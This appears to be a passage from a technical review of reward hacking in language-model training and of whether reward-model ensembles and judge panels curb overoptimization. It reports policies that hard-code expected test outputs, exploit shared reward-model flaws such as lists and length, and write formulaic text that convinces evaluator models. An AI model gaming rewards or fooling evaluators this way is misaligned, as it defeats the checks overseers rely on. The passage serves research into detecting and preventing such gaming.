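That grouping matters because some exploits transfer between problems more easily than others. In one of Deng and colleagues' coding environments, a policy could earn full reward by passing a few visible tests. Before training, it did this more often with flawed programs than by hard-coding the expected outputs, but hard-coding eventually dominated. A count of rewarded answers would have predicted the opposite. Hard-coding probably won because the same method works on every problem, whereas each flawed program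 that passes does so for a different accidental reason. The strings that Lyu and colleagues planted also work on every problem, which may be why a simple count predicted the outcome so well.

Exposure can also be zero for a bad behavior that training nevertheless encourages. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If $s$ measures how strongly an answer shows some trait and $\omega$ is the factor by which a training step changes the answer's probability, the average level $T$ of the trait changes by

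$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

A trait spreads whenever it tends to accompany rewarded answers, even if it does nothing to earn the reward. In one experiment, a small Qwen model trained on multiple-choice arithmetic with a hint from the user in each prompt, and received reward only for correct answers. When the hints were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in later tests. The reward had never accepted a wrong answer, so an audit of false positives would have found nothing. The fault lay in the prompts, where following the hints often led to rewarded answers.

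### Early warnings during training

Signs from early in a training run might help when a prediction made before training is uncertain. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to estimate the rate of exploits too rare to find by ordinary sampling. It started the model's reasoning with a few words that lead towards an exploit and counted how often one followed. It then weighted each success by how likely the model was to begin that way by itself. To get natural openings, it fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits without any reasoning, then took the openings from the reasoning that the copy produced.

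The method's estimates were far too low. At the first checkpoint, it estimated 3 exploits per billion answers, but the real rate was about 3 in 10,000. Most early exploits came from ordinary reasoning that happened to end in exploitative code, so openings about cheating missed them. Monitors that look for signs of intent in a model's reasoning would probably miss these exploits too.

The trend in the estimates was more informative. Over the first few checkpoints, it perfectly separated six cases in which a type of exploit later exceeded 10% of answers from ten in which it did not. However, EleutherAI used supervised fine-tuning as a stand-in for reinforcement learning, and most of the ten cases came from models that had never trained on exploits. EleutherAI acknowledges that separating these cases is much easier than predicting what a single reinforcement learning run will do.

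*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) estimates how many training steps remain before sustained exploitation begins by probing each checkpoint with a fixed set of answers that score highly on the proxy but fail the gold measure. When the probe's value reached about 0.55, sustained exploitation began within about 20 steps; at 0.15, it took more than 60. The probe was informative even at checkpoints where exploits were still rare. If a run against the reward model alone appears free of exploitation at its planned end, a tester could use the probe to decide whether to continue for another 50 steps.

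## What happens to one model's flaws when several are combined?

A flaw that a policy would exploit in one reward model may do little harm in an ensemble if the other members give the exploit low scores. The amount of protection depends on how the scores are combined and how many members have the same flaw.

### Combination rules

Suppose an ensemble has $k$ members, and member $i$ gives an answer the score $r_i$. Most work uses one of three rules:

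$$\text{mean: } \bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i \qquad \text{minimum: } \min_i r_i \qquad \text{variance penalty: } \bar r - \frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2$$

The variance penalty lowers the reward of answers on which the members disagree, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The table shows the rules applied to an ensemble of four.

| Answer | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Penalty, λ = 0.1 | Penalty, λ = 0.5 |
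|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit of one member | 8, −1, −1, −1 | 1.25 | −1 | −0.27 | −6.34 |
| Good answer | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Good answer that one member underrates | 2, 2, 2, −3 | 0.75 | −3 | 0.28 | −1.59 |
| Dull answer | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exploit of every member | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Averaging the four members' scores ranks the answer that exploits one member's flaw above the good answer, 1.25 to 1, even though the other three members score it below zero. Using the minimum score instead ranks the good answer higher, as does adding a small penalty for variance to the mean.

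Taking the minimum fails when a single member scores a good answer too low. Suppose three members give a good answer a score of 2 and the fourth mistakenly gives it −3. The minimum then ranks it below the dull answer, and a policy trained on the minimum would learn to give dull answers. Adding members makes this error more common. If each member wrongly gives a very low score to 5% of good answers, independently of the others, the minimum of five members is very low for 23% of them.

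No rule helps against an exploit that every member overrates.

The variance penalty also has a stranger problem. Suppose one member scores an answer at 8 and the other three score it at 1. With λ = 0.5 its reward is −1.84, so the dull answer wins, although every member scores it lower. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, explain such results by deriving all three rules from one formula:

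$$\tilde r = -\beta \log\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i e^{-r_i/\beta}\right)$$

The formula gives the lowest reward an adversary can reach by shifting weight toward the members with low scores, when each nat of KL divergence from equal weights adds $\beta$ to the reward. When $\beta$ is very large, the weights stay nearly equal and the formula approaches the mean. When $\beta$ is close to zero, nearly all the weight goes to the lowest score and the formula approaches the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula equals the variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

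Three scores of 1 and one of 8 are far from normally distributed. For that answer, the full formula with β = 1 gives 1.29, and its result can never be lower than the lowest member's score. Small ensembles also estimate the variance poorly. With five members, the typical error is 71% even if the scores are normally distributed.

### A common scale

All these rules assume that a score of 1 means the same thing for every member. The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't ensure this, since adding a constant to all of a member's scores for a prompt doesn't change the preferences it predicts.

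If one member's scores for a prompt all lie ten points below the others', the minimum is always that member's score, and the ensemble is no better than a single reward model. Such offsets also distort the variance penalty. They don't affect how the mean ranks answers to the same prompt, since they shift all the answers' mean scores equally.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, fix the constant during training. For each pair of answers, they add a small penalty proportional to

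$$\big(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-)\big)^2$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ the rejected one. This keeps the two scores centred on zero without changing which is higher.

The spread of each member's scores also matters, even when the scores are combined by taking the mean. If one member's scores range from −30 to 30 and the others' from −3 to 3, the first member mostly determines the mean. A tester can correct this by having every member score the same set of answers and dividing each member's scores by their standard deviation.

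### The first tests, with an artificial gold model

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) was the first study of whether ensembles prevent overoptimization in language models. The researchers followed the design of Gao and colleagues. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labeled the better of two answers to each of 46,000 prompts, and the researchers trained the proxies on these labels. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

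Each ensemble had five members trained on the same data. They differed only in random seed, which set the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training examples. In the main experiments, each member had 44 million parameters and the policy had 1.4 billion.

Under best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt (8.4 nats), the ensembles achieved a final gold reward about 30% higher than the average single member when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when a quarter were wrong. Gold reward never fell when the members' scores were combined by taking the minimum or by penalizing variance, but it did fall when they were averaged and the labels were noisy.

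PPO was a harder test. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization over 3,000 training steps but didn't eliminate it. With a small KL penalty of 0.01, both prevented it without noticeably reducing gold reward. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, which held the policy back considerably. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty works much like early stopping. If that was also true here, the ensemble let the policy move farther safely, and the small penalty kept it within that safe distance.

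The mean apparently did worse because training on it led the policy to answers that only some members overrated, like the one-member exploit in the table. With noisy labels, the variance of the members' scores grew about 2.5-fold during PPO when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20% when it trained with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1.

Ensembles of four or five members worked best. Four did noticeably better than three, while a fifth usually added little. The strength of the variance penalty, $\lambda$, hardly mattered within a reasonable range. Hahami and colleagues propose setting it from the KL penalty, $\beta$, with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. But $\beta = 0.01$ then gives $\lambda = 50$, which is 500 times the value in the PPO run just described. A developer should test such a strong penalty before relying on it.

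These results probably overstate how much combining real reward models helps. The gold model was correct by definition, and the labels were reversed at random, so the errors had no pattern for all the members to learn. The design therefore left out the systematic biases in human comparisons, which are a major source of shared error.

### Members with different pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues used real human comparisons and varied how much the combined models had in common. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in random seed, which set their starting weights and the part of a large text collection they learned from. They then fine-tuned each five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models per size and task.

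The experiments compared two kinds of reward model ensemble, each with five members. In a *pretrain ensemble*, every member has a different pretraining seed. In a *finetune ensemble*, the members come from the same pretrained model and differ only in the fine-tuning seed. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles without factual errors. A larger T5 reward model, trained on the same comparisons, served as the gold measure.

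The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. On Reddit summaries, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But they often disagreed about which of many answers was best. Given 64 summaries, two models with the same pretraining picked the same one 43% of the time, and two with different pretraining did so 26% of the time.

They also had the other reward models score each model's chosen summaries. According to the model that made the choice, selection improved the summaries by 2.21 points on average. Models with the same pretraining put the gain at 1.96, and models with different pretraining put it at 1.68. So about a quarter of the apparent gain was specific to one pretrained model and its fine-tuning, and models that shared its pretraining missed more than half of that excess. (The paper's abstract states that optimizing for one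 reward model does not improve the score from another. In these best-of-n tests it does, but by less.)

Combining members with different pretraining should therefore remove more errors, and the results agreed. Reward models with 3 billion parameters were used to choose the best of 64 Reddit summaries. The chosen summary beat one from the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with the mean of a finetune ensemble and 90.0% with the mean of a pretrain ensemble. The choice of rule made less difference. Taking the minimum gave 88.3% with the pretrain ensemble, and the mean was usually the best rule or close to it. The more cautious rules were slightly ahead only with the smallest members on this task, perhaps because those members disagreed more.

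Reinforcement learning optimized harder against the ensembles. The next table shows gold reward on the assistant task after training with the smallest reward models, at three strengths of the KL penalty.

| Source of the reward | KL penalty 0.1 | KL penalty 0.05 | KL penalty 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Finetune ensemble, mean | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

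At the strongest penalty the three are nearly equal, because the policy can't move far enough to exploit any of them. At the weakest, the finetune ensemble gives little protection and the pretrain ensemble gives a lot, though gold reward under the pretrain ensemble has also started to fall. With 3-billion-parameter members, gold reward under both ensembles was still rising at a penalty of 0.01, the weakest tested.

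Even these figures may overstate how well the ensembles perform, since the gold model learned from the same comparisons as the members. Eisenstein and colleagues found more overoptimization when they had PaLM 2, a Google language model, compare the answers instead.

### Exploits that every member accepted

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for ways in which the trained policies' answers had become unlike both the starting policy's and those in the human comparisons. They found five that the pretrain ensemble didn't prevent:

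- The assistant wrote about half of its answers as lists. In the human comparisons, only about 8% of answers were lists, and lists were no more common among preferred answers than among rejected ones.
- Reddit summaries became twice as long.
- The longest passage that those summaries shared with the original post also doubled in length.
- News summaries became much shorter, which leaves less room for factual errors.
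- News summaries also left out most of the numbers, which are easy to get wrong.

Policies trained on the members one at a time showed the same habits. The share of lists rose to about half with three of the five members and also with the ensemble, so averaging the members' rewards can pass on a flaw even when its strength varies among them. On news summaries, the ensembles barely improved on single reward models, and varying the pretraining seed made little difference. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that factual accuracy is such a narrow goal that every reward model leads to the same simple strategy of saying less.

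The raters had slightly preferred longer Reddit summaries, so the length exploit exaggerates a preference already in the data. The lists are more worrying because nothing obvious in the comparisons favoured them. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the members of an ensemble tend to disagree about borderline cases but can all make the same mistake on answers far from their training data. Optimization moves the policy toward those answers. A variance penalty doesn't help with them, because the members' wrong scores are close together.

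### Cheaper ensembles

Pretraining five language models is too expensive for most developers, and even running five reward models during training takes a lot of memory. A less demanding design is a single network, or *backbone*, with several output layers that each produce a score. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) compared three such output layers with three separate reward models, each with 1.3 billion parameters. Both ensembles used the minimum of their three scores, and the gold model had 6.7 billion parameters. The two ensembles achieved similar gold reward, and both did better than ordinary PPO with one reward model.

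The three separate models also came from the same pretrained model, so this result doesn't show that a shared backbone is as good as full diversity. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving found in 2022 that disagreement within such an ensemble was only weakly related to the members' actual errors. They thought this was partly because the members came from one language model. A compromise is to give each member its own LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights inside the shared network. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which adapters prevented exploitation better than separate output layers did.

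*Weight averaging* merges the members into one model before any scoring takes place. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, fine-tune $M$ reward models from the same pretrained model, with different data orders, learning rates and dropout rates (how often training switches off parts of the network at random). They then average the weights $\phi_i$:

$$\phi_{\text{WARM}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i$$

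A weight-averaged reward model takes no more compute to run than a single one. Averaging the weights of unrelated networks would normally produce a useless model, and the method works for these reward models only because shared pretraining keeps them similar. It therefore can't use the differences in pretraining that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

Ramé and colleagues use a simplified model to explain how combining models affects their flaws. Suppose each fine-tuning run has probability $p$ of learning to rely on some feature of an answer. When many runs are combined, the feature's influence is proportional to $p$ if their scores are averaged and to $p^2$ if their weights are averaged. A flaw that one run in five learns therefore keeps 20% of its influence under score averaging and 4% under weight averaging. A flaw that every run learns keeps all of its influence under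 both methods.

In experiments on Reddit summaries, a policy trained against a reward model made by averaging the weights of several models won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained against a single reward model. The judge was the same language model that had labelled the training data. Real quality still fell eventually, but later than with a single reward model. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed the fall further but did not raise peak quality. Averaging weights also did better than averaging the models' scores, but the comparison used only two models for score averaging, to save computation.

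*Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested weight averaging on a flaw that averaging is not expected to remove. The averaged reward model scored biased answers above unbiased ones, as did two other reward models designed to resist exploitation. Under PPO, the bias grew with all three models, but much faster with the averaged one. Under best-of-n, the bias grew with the number of samples, at nearly the same rate for all three.

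### Do the results hold for larger models and judges?

Later work mostly supports the early findings. *Reusing Embeddings* (2025) repeated the ensemble experiments on answers from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using much simpler reward models that score an answer from a stored numerical summary of its text. Averaging ten reward models again reduced overoptimization, but the benefit shrank when fewer than 5% of the labels were wrong. This fits the 2023 finding that ensembles helped most when labels were noisy.

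*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) allows a rough comparison of the rules on Llama 3 8B. The paper proposes its own remedy, a penalty on certain changes in the policy's internal activations, and uses GPT-4 to compare the resulting policy with policies trained in other ways. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the paper's policy, so a lower figure is better for the method in that row.

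| Opponent | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | General instructions | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, plain PPO | 76% | 78% | 68% | 66% |
| One reward model, KL penalty | 59% | 46% | 51% | 57% |
| Ensemble, mean | 64% | 66% | 57% | 52% |
| Ensemble, minimum | 48% | 63% | 45% | 56% |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 59% | 64% | 49% | 40% |
| Averaged weights | 56% | 57% | 53% | 43% |

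Every method of combining reward models did better than plain PPO with a single reward model. But a single reward model with a KL penalty often did about as well as the combinations, and it did clearly better on harmlessness. The best method of combining models also varied by task. The evidence is indirect because GPT-4 never compared the ensembles with each other.

Results for language models acting as judges are less encouraging. *EvoLM* (2026) tried several ways of combining rewards from five small judges, which came from four model families and had roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters each. The policy trained with a single judge averaged 69.3% on a set of benchmarks, while those trained with combined rewards averaged 66.2% to 67.7%. According to the paper, the likely explanation is that the judges are calibrated differently, so averaging their scores can scramble the ranking of answers.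 These figures measure the quality of the trained policies, not whether combining judges delayed overoptimization.

Adding weak judges can also make a panel worse. In *CoEval* (2026), adding six judges that gave random scores to a panel of four lowered the accuracy of the plain mean to 0.16, while weighting each judge by its agreement with the rest kept accuracy at 0.25. This weighting removes judges whose errors are random, but it is risky against exploits because, if most of the panel shares a flaw, the judge that gets the answer right agrees least with the others and loses its influence.

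Agreement among judges can be weak evidence that they are right. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) had language models predict the results of A/B tests, in which a company measures which of two versions of something does better with users. After correction for chance, judges that differed in model or prompt agreed with each other three to four times as strongly as with the real results. A panel of 16 votes contained about as much information as two independent votes. Predicting user behavior is harder than grading most answers, so judges may share fewer errors on other tasks.

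Using judges from different companies does not guarantee independent errors either. Mahmoud and colleagues checked a rubric judge against a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel counted a criterion as satisfied only if all three models marked it satisfied, which is the minimum rule applied to yes-or-no verdicts. Even this panel missed the decline in accuracy and relevance described earlier, because all three judges worked from the same rubric.

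## Do tests of single models predict how an ensemble fails?

Tests of single models predict an ensemble's failures well only when its members share the same flaws. If just one member overrates an answer, testing that member alone exaggerates the risk to the ensemble, because the other members' low scores can outweigh the error. An ensemble can also fail on an answer that none of the single-model tests found, if every member overrates that answer somewhat but overrates some other answer more.

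In the following example, an ensemble averages the scores of four members, A to D, which use the same scale as the gold reward.

| Answer | Gold reward | A | B | C | D | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit of A | 0 | 7 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Exploit of B | 0 | −1 | 7 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Exploit of C | 0 | −1 | −1 | 7 | −1 | 1 |
| Exploit of D | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 7 | 1 |
| Good answer | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
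| Plausible wrong answer | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A search against A alone finds A's exploit, which scores 7, and searches against the other members find theirs. The ensemble ranks all four exploits below the good answer. It gives its highest score to the plausible wrong answer, which no solo search finds. If the developer had already repaired the four exploits, every solo search would find the plausible wrong answer, and the solo tests would predict the ensemble's failure.

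The turning points differ too. Suppose the starting policy gives each private exploit once in 1,000 answers and the plausible wrong answer once in 20,000. Best-of-1,000 against A alone then picks A's exploit for 63% of prompts. Against the ensemble, best-of-1,000 picks the plausible wrong answer for only 5% of prompts, and reaching 63% takes 20,000 samples per prompt. A developer who used A's turning point to decide when to stop optimizing against the ensemble would stop far too early.

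As shown earlier, an exploit that only one member of an ensemble overrates can still get the highest average score if that member overrates it enough. Testing that member alone shows how much it overrates the exploit, but not whether the other members' scores are low enough to offset this.

### How much error survives averaging

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Fariya Afrin and Ibne Farabi Shihab calculate how much an ensemble can differ from its members. They treat a member's score as the answer's true quality, plus a constant for the prompt, plus an error that varies from answer to answer. If the errors of $k$ members all have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the error of their mean score has variance

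$$v = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\right)$$

Survey statisticians have used the same formula for decades. Afrin and Shihab connect it to optimization by assuming that the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Best-of-n then overstates the quality of the answers it selects, on average, by at most

$$\sqrt{2v\log n}$$

This leaves out the constant for the prompt, because it doesn't affect which answer is selected. The proof starts from the fact that the selected answer's error can't exceed the largest error among the $n$ answers. For any positive $\lambda$, the expected largest error is at most $(\log n)/\lambda + \lambda v/2$, which is smallest when $\lambda = \sqrt{2\log n / v}$.

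The next table applies the formula to members with $\sigma = 1$ and $n = 1{,}000$. The last two columns give the actual averages if quality is also standard normal, as in the pure-noise example in the best-of-n discussion.

| Source of the reward | Error variance | Bound on overstatement | Actual overstatement | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one member | 1 | 3.72 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| Four members, ρ = 0.75 | 0.81 | 3.35 | 1.96 | 2.41 |
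| Four members, ρ = 0 | 0.25 | 1.86 | 0.72 | 2.90 |

Testing each of the eight models in these two ensembles alone would give the results in the first row. Yet one ensemble removes about two thirds of the overstatement, while the correlated one removes only a seventh. Adding members wouldn't fix the correlated ensemble, because $v$ approaches $\rho\sigma^2$ as $k$ grows. With $\rho = 0.75$, the bound never falls below 3.22.

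The formula suits best-of-n better than reinforcement learning. Afrin and Shihab extend it to searches that use earlier scores to decide what to try next, but only if the errors still average zero and have light tails given the search's full history so far. They warn that repeated policy training can break this condition because it moves the policy toward answers whose scores are no longer calibrated.

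Monteiro Paes and colleagues approach the same question in terms of the distance between the proxy and the gold reward on the starting policy's answers. They prove that if this distance is small, the gains from optimizing the proxy carry over to the gold reward, and they derive how fast averaging shrinks it. Here too, shared error limits how close averaging can bring the ensemble to the gold reward.

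### Why agreement doesn't rule out shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that, without further assumptions, a tester cannot detect shared error from the members' scores alone. Suppose each answer's true value were higher by some amount $h$, which can differ between answers but averages zero for each prompt, and every member's error on that answer were lower by the same $h$. The scores would not change, and neither would anything calculated from them, including how much the members disagree. If four members all score an answer 3, it may be worth 3, or it may be worth 0 and all four may overrate it by 3, and only information from outside the ensemble can show which is true.

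Disagreement measures the part of the error that averaging removes. Afrin and Shihab measure it with the same variance that the variance penalty uses. If the members have the same constant for each prompt, its expected value is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{k-1}{k}\,(1-\rho)$$

Adding this to $v$ gives exactly $\sigma^2$. With four members and $\sigma = 1$, a correlation of 0.75 gives a disagreement of 0.19 and an error variance of 0.81 in the mean. A correlation of 0 gives a disagreement of 0.75 and an error variance of 0.25. So if members are of equal quality, an ensemble whose members disagree more is safer to average.

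This relationship makes solo tests more useful because it gives the ensemble's error variance without any search against the ensemble. A tester measures each member's error variance against a gold reward, has all members score the same pool of answers, and subtracts their disagreement from the average error variance. This also works when the members' error variances differ. However, the result describes typical errors, and a rare exploit can still dominate under heavy optimization.

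### Errors in the gold measure

Random noise in the gold measure looks exactly like an error shared by every ensemble member. When the measure rates an answer too low, every member seems to overrate it by the same amount. If the noise has variance $\tau^2$, it adds $\tau^2$ to the apparent error variance of each member and of the ensemble mean, but doesn't change how much the members disagree.

For example, suppose four members have independent errors with variance 1, and the gold measure has noise with variance 0.5. Each member's error variance would appear to be 1.5, and the error variance of their mean would appear to be 0.75 instead of 0.25. The tester would calculate a correlation of 0.33 between the members' errors and wrongly conclude that the four members are worth only two independent ones.

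A flaw that the gold measure shares with the ensemble's members is more dangerous than noise in the gold measure, because the shared flaw hides the members' error, while noise exaggerates it. The same is true in tests of a single model.

Afrin and Shihab correct for noise by using two gold measures whose errors are unrelated to each other and to the members' errors. The tester calculates the ensemble's error on each answer once with each measure, then uses the covariance between the two sets of results to estimate the error's variance. Each measure's noise appears in only one set, so it averages out. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, a single noisy measure gave estimates of up to 1.63, while two measures gave about 0.62 at every noise level.

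Suitable pairs are hard to find outside a simulation. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models built on Llama 3 and Mistral. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on grade-school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one model must be a poor guide to quality on those prompts. Afrin and Shihab recommend measures that work in different ways, such as a program that checks answers and a learned judge. Human ratings could replace the program for open-ended prompts, but reward models learn some of their flaws from human ratings, so the ratings and the judge would not be fully independent.

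### Measurements on real ensembles

Afrin and Shihab also measured how much averaging helps with small public reward models. They report the *effective number of members*, $\sigma^2/v$, which is the number of independent members that would give the same error variance. An ensemble of two DeBERTa models, one Gemma model and one Mistral model had about 1.5 effective members on answers from either of two small policies.

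Under best-of-32, the ensemble overstated the quality of the selected answers by 0.80 for one policy and 0.69 for the other, compared with 1.19 and 1.27 for a single DeBERTa model. The answers improved less, with their average shortfall from the best of the 32 falling from 1.80 to 1.62 for the first policy and from 1.72 to 1.45 for the second. The gold measure was a Llama-based reward model, so its noise may have made the ensemble members look more alike than they were. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of adding members from the effect of which members were added.

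A second experiment avoided both problems. Afrin and Shihab formed all 31 possible ensembles from five reward models, including the five with a single member, and used each one to pick from the same 32 answers to each of 320 grade-school mathematics problems. The gold measure was whether the final answer was correct. Averaging all five models led to a correct pick 2.8 percentage points more often than using a typical single model, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8 points.

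They then compared ways of combining the five models on 120 test problems.

| Rule | Problems with a correct answer selected |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 9 |
| CARE, which models shared causes of error | 11 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Weights based on how the members' errors vary together | 13 |

None of these rules is clearly better than the mean, since each differs from it by at most three problems. The experiment couldn't have revealed a small difference, because the policy that wrote the answers got only 3% of them right, and 59% of the problems had no correct answer to select.

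A developer would ideally have a guarantee that an ensemble is safe up to a certain $n$. Afrin and Shihab derive one that needs two gold measures and a sample of answer pairs, and doesn't assume normally distributed errors. With 80 pairs, the guarantee was valid but useless, because in all 855 combinations of ensemble, rule and $n$ it only limited the loss from selection to 1, on a quality scale that ran from 0 to 1. The allowance for sampling error in the estimated variance was 0.61, while the estimate was typically 0.017. They calculate that shrinking the allowance to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

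### Members from different companies

Choosing ensemble members from different developers makes their errors less alike, but by less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas random choice would give 33%. On the other, the figures were 42% and 13%.

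Some of this agreement is expected, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. But agreement was stronger between more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for shared companies and architectures. On the first leaderboard, an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy was associated with about 5 points more agreement, while coming from the same company added only 2 points. A developer who picks the most accurate model from each company may therefore choose members that fail together.

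Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found this in a panel of language model judges. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. Kohli used the same formula for the effective number of members, with right and wrong verdicts in place of scores. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and a panel of the best judge from each family was equivalent to only 1.93. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

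Unanimity was also weak evidence that a verdict was correct. All nine judges agreed on 319 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and reduced the effective number of judges to 1.94.

Noise in the gold labels looks like shared error, but it explains only a small part of Kohli's result. Each label was the majority view of the 100 people, which is doubtful on items that divided them. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, however, the effective number rose to just 2.67. On RewardBench answer pairs, which have definite labels, it was 1.99.

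Kim, Garg and Kohli all studied fixed questions, but Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, optimized a policy against a panel. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on grade-school mathematics without showing it the correct answers. The reward was the log probability that an evaluator would say "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. At first the policy was its own evaluator. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but much later it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to repeat its final answer and to write that "the only logical conclusion" was that the answer was correct.

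They then averaged this reward with those from three frozen evaluators (a Llama, a SmolLM3 and a Mistral model). The same late collapse followed, and the policy again wrote formulaic reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted. Averaging logarithms should have made this harder, because one evaluator's very low probability then has much more influence than it would in an average of the probabilities themselves. In this case, the single-evaluator run predicted how the ensemble would fail. Showing a single evaluator the correct answer on 1% of prompts prevented most of the collapse, which adding three evaluators had not done.

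### Rewards with different aims

The earliest comparison of separate and joint peaks is in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* by Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023). They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other whether its intent matched, such as asking a question or giving information. The gold measure averaged several other statistics about the quality and variety of the text.

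When they trained on each reward alone, without a KL penalty, the gold measure rose and then fell. They recorded both rewards throughout these runs, fitted a surface that predicts the gold measure from the two together, and found that its highest point was at different reward values from the two separate peaks. One reason is that the rewards are correlated. Training on one also changes the other, so the peak measured for one reward depends partly on how the other changed.

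This result is a reason to be cautious about combining turning points found for each reward alone, but it isn't strong evidence about ensembles of reward models. The joint peak was estimated from a fitted surface, and none of the runs reached it. GPT-2 is also very small by current standards, and the two rewards measured different things, while the members of an ensemble usually estimate the same thing.

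Experiments in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) show that the way two rewards interact can matter more than the flaws of either one. The experiments rewarded policies for correct answers to mathematics problems and for answers shorter than 200 tokens. After training on correctness alone, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy solved 63% of test problems in at least one of four attempts. After training on the average of the two rewards, it solved 22%, and its answers were bare guesses of about nine tokens. Training on the minimum of the two rewards gave the same result.

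A run on the brevity reward alone would reveal that the policy learns to give bare guesses, and a run on correctness alone would show no problem. Neither run would show which reward the policy will pursue when the two are combined. Li and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of GRPO with two yes-or-no rewards, that the policy comes to pursue whichever reward is easier to earn, as long as the rule treats both alike.

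Giving the easier reward a small weight doesn't reliably help. Suppose a policy gives eight wrong answers to a hard problem, and only one of them is short. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the short answer gets the same advantage whether brevity has a weight of 0.5 or 0.01. In another of their experiments, the second reward favored negative final answers and had a weight of 0.1. The 4-billion-parameter policy was almost unaffected, but the 1.7-billion-parameter one gave negative answers nearly every time.

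Li and colleagues did find solo runs useful for deciding how to combine rewards. They trained on each reward alone for 300 steps and measured the KL distance per token. They then trusted the reward that moved the policy least, and counted the other only when an answer also satisfied the trusted one. This procedure chose correctness as the trusted reward in every setting. The 4-billion-parameter policy then solved 58% of problems, and its answers were 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone.

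Optimizing against each reward alone identified which one to trust, but it didn't predict when or how the combination would fail. The method also needs one reward that deserves priority. In the experiments, that reward was an exact check of the answer, and an ensemble of similar reward models has no comparable check.

### What a solo test should record

No published study seems to have tested several similar reward models individually, used the results to predict how their ensemble would fail, and then optimized against the ensemble to check. Lyu and colleagues successfully predicted which flaw a policy would exploit first, but only for single judges.

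Most importantly, a solo test doesn't show how the ensemble's other members score the exploits it finds. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives a small example. Wang trained two small policies against Qwen judges of three sizes, then had a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge score wrong answers that had fooled those judges. The table shows how much more often the Llama judge accepted these answers than the starting policy's ordinary wrong ones. A value of 0 means no more often, and 1 means it accepted all of them.

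| Judge that the answers had fooled | Result with the Llama judge |
|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | −0.18 to 0.05 |
| Qwen, 3 and 7 billion parameters | 0.07 to 0.36 |

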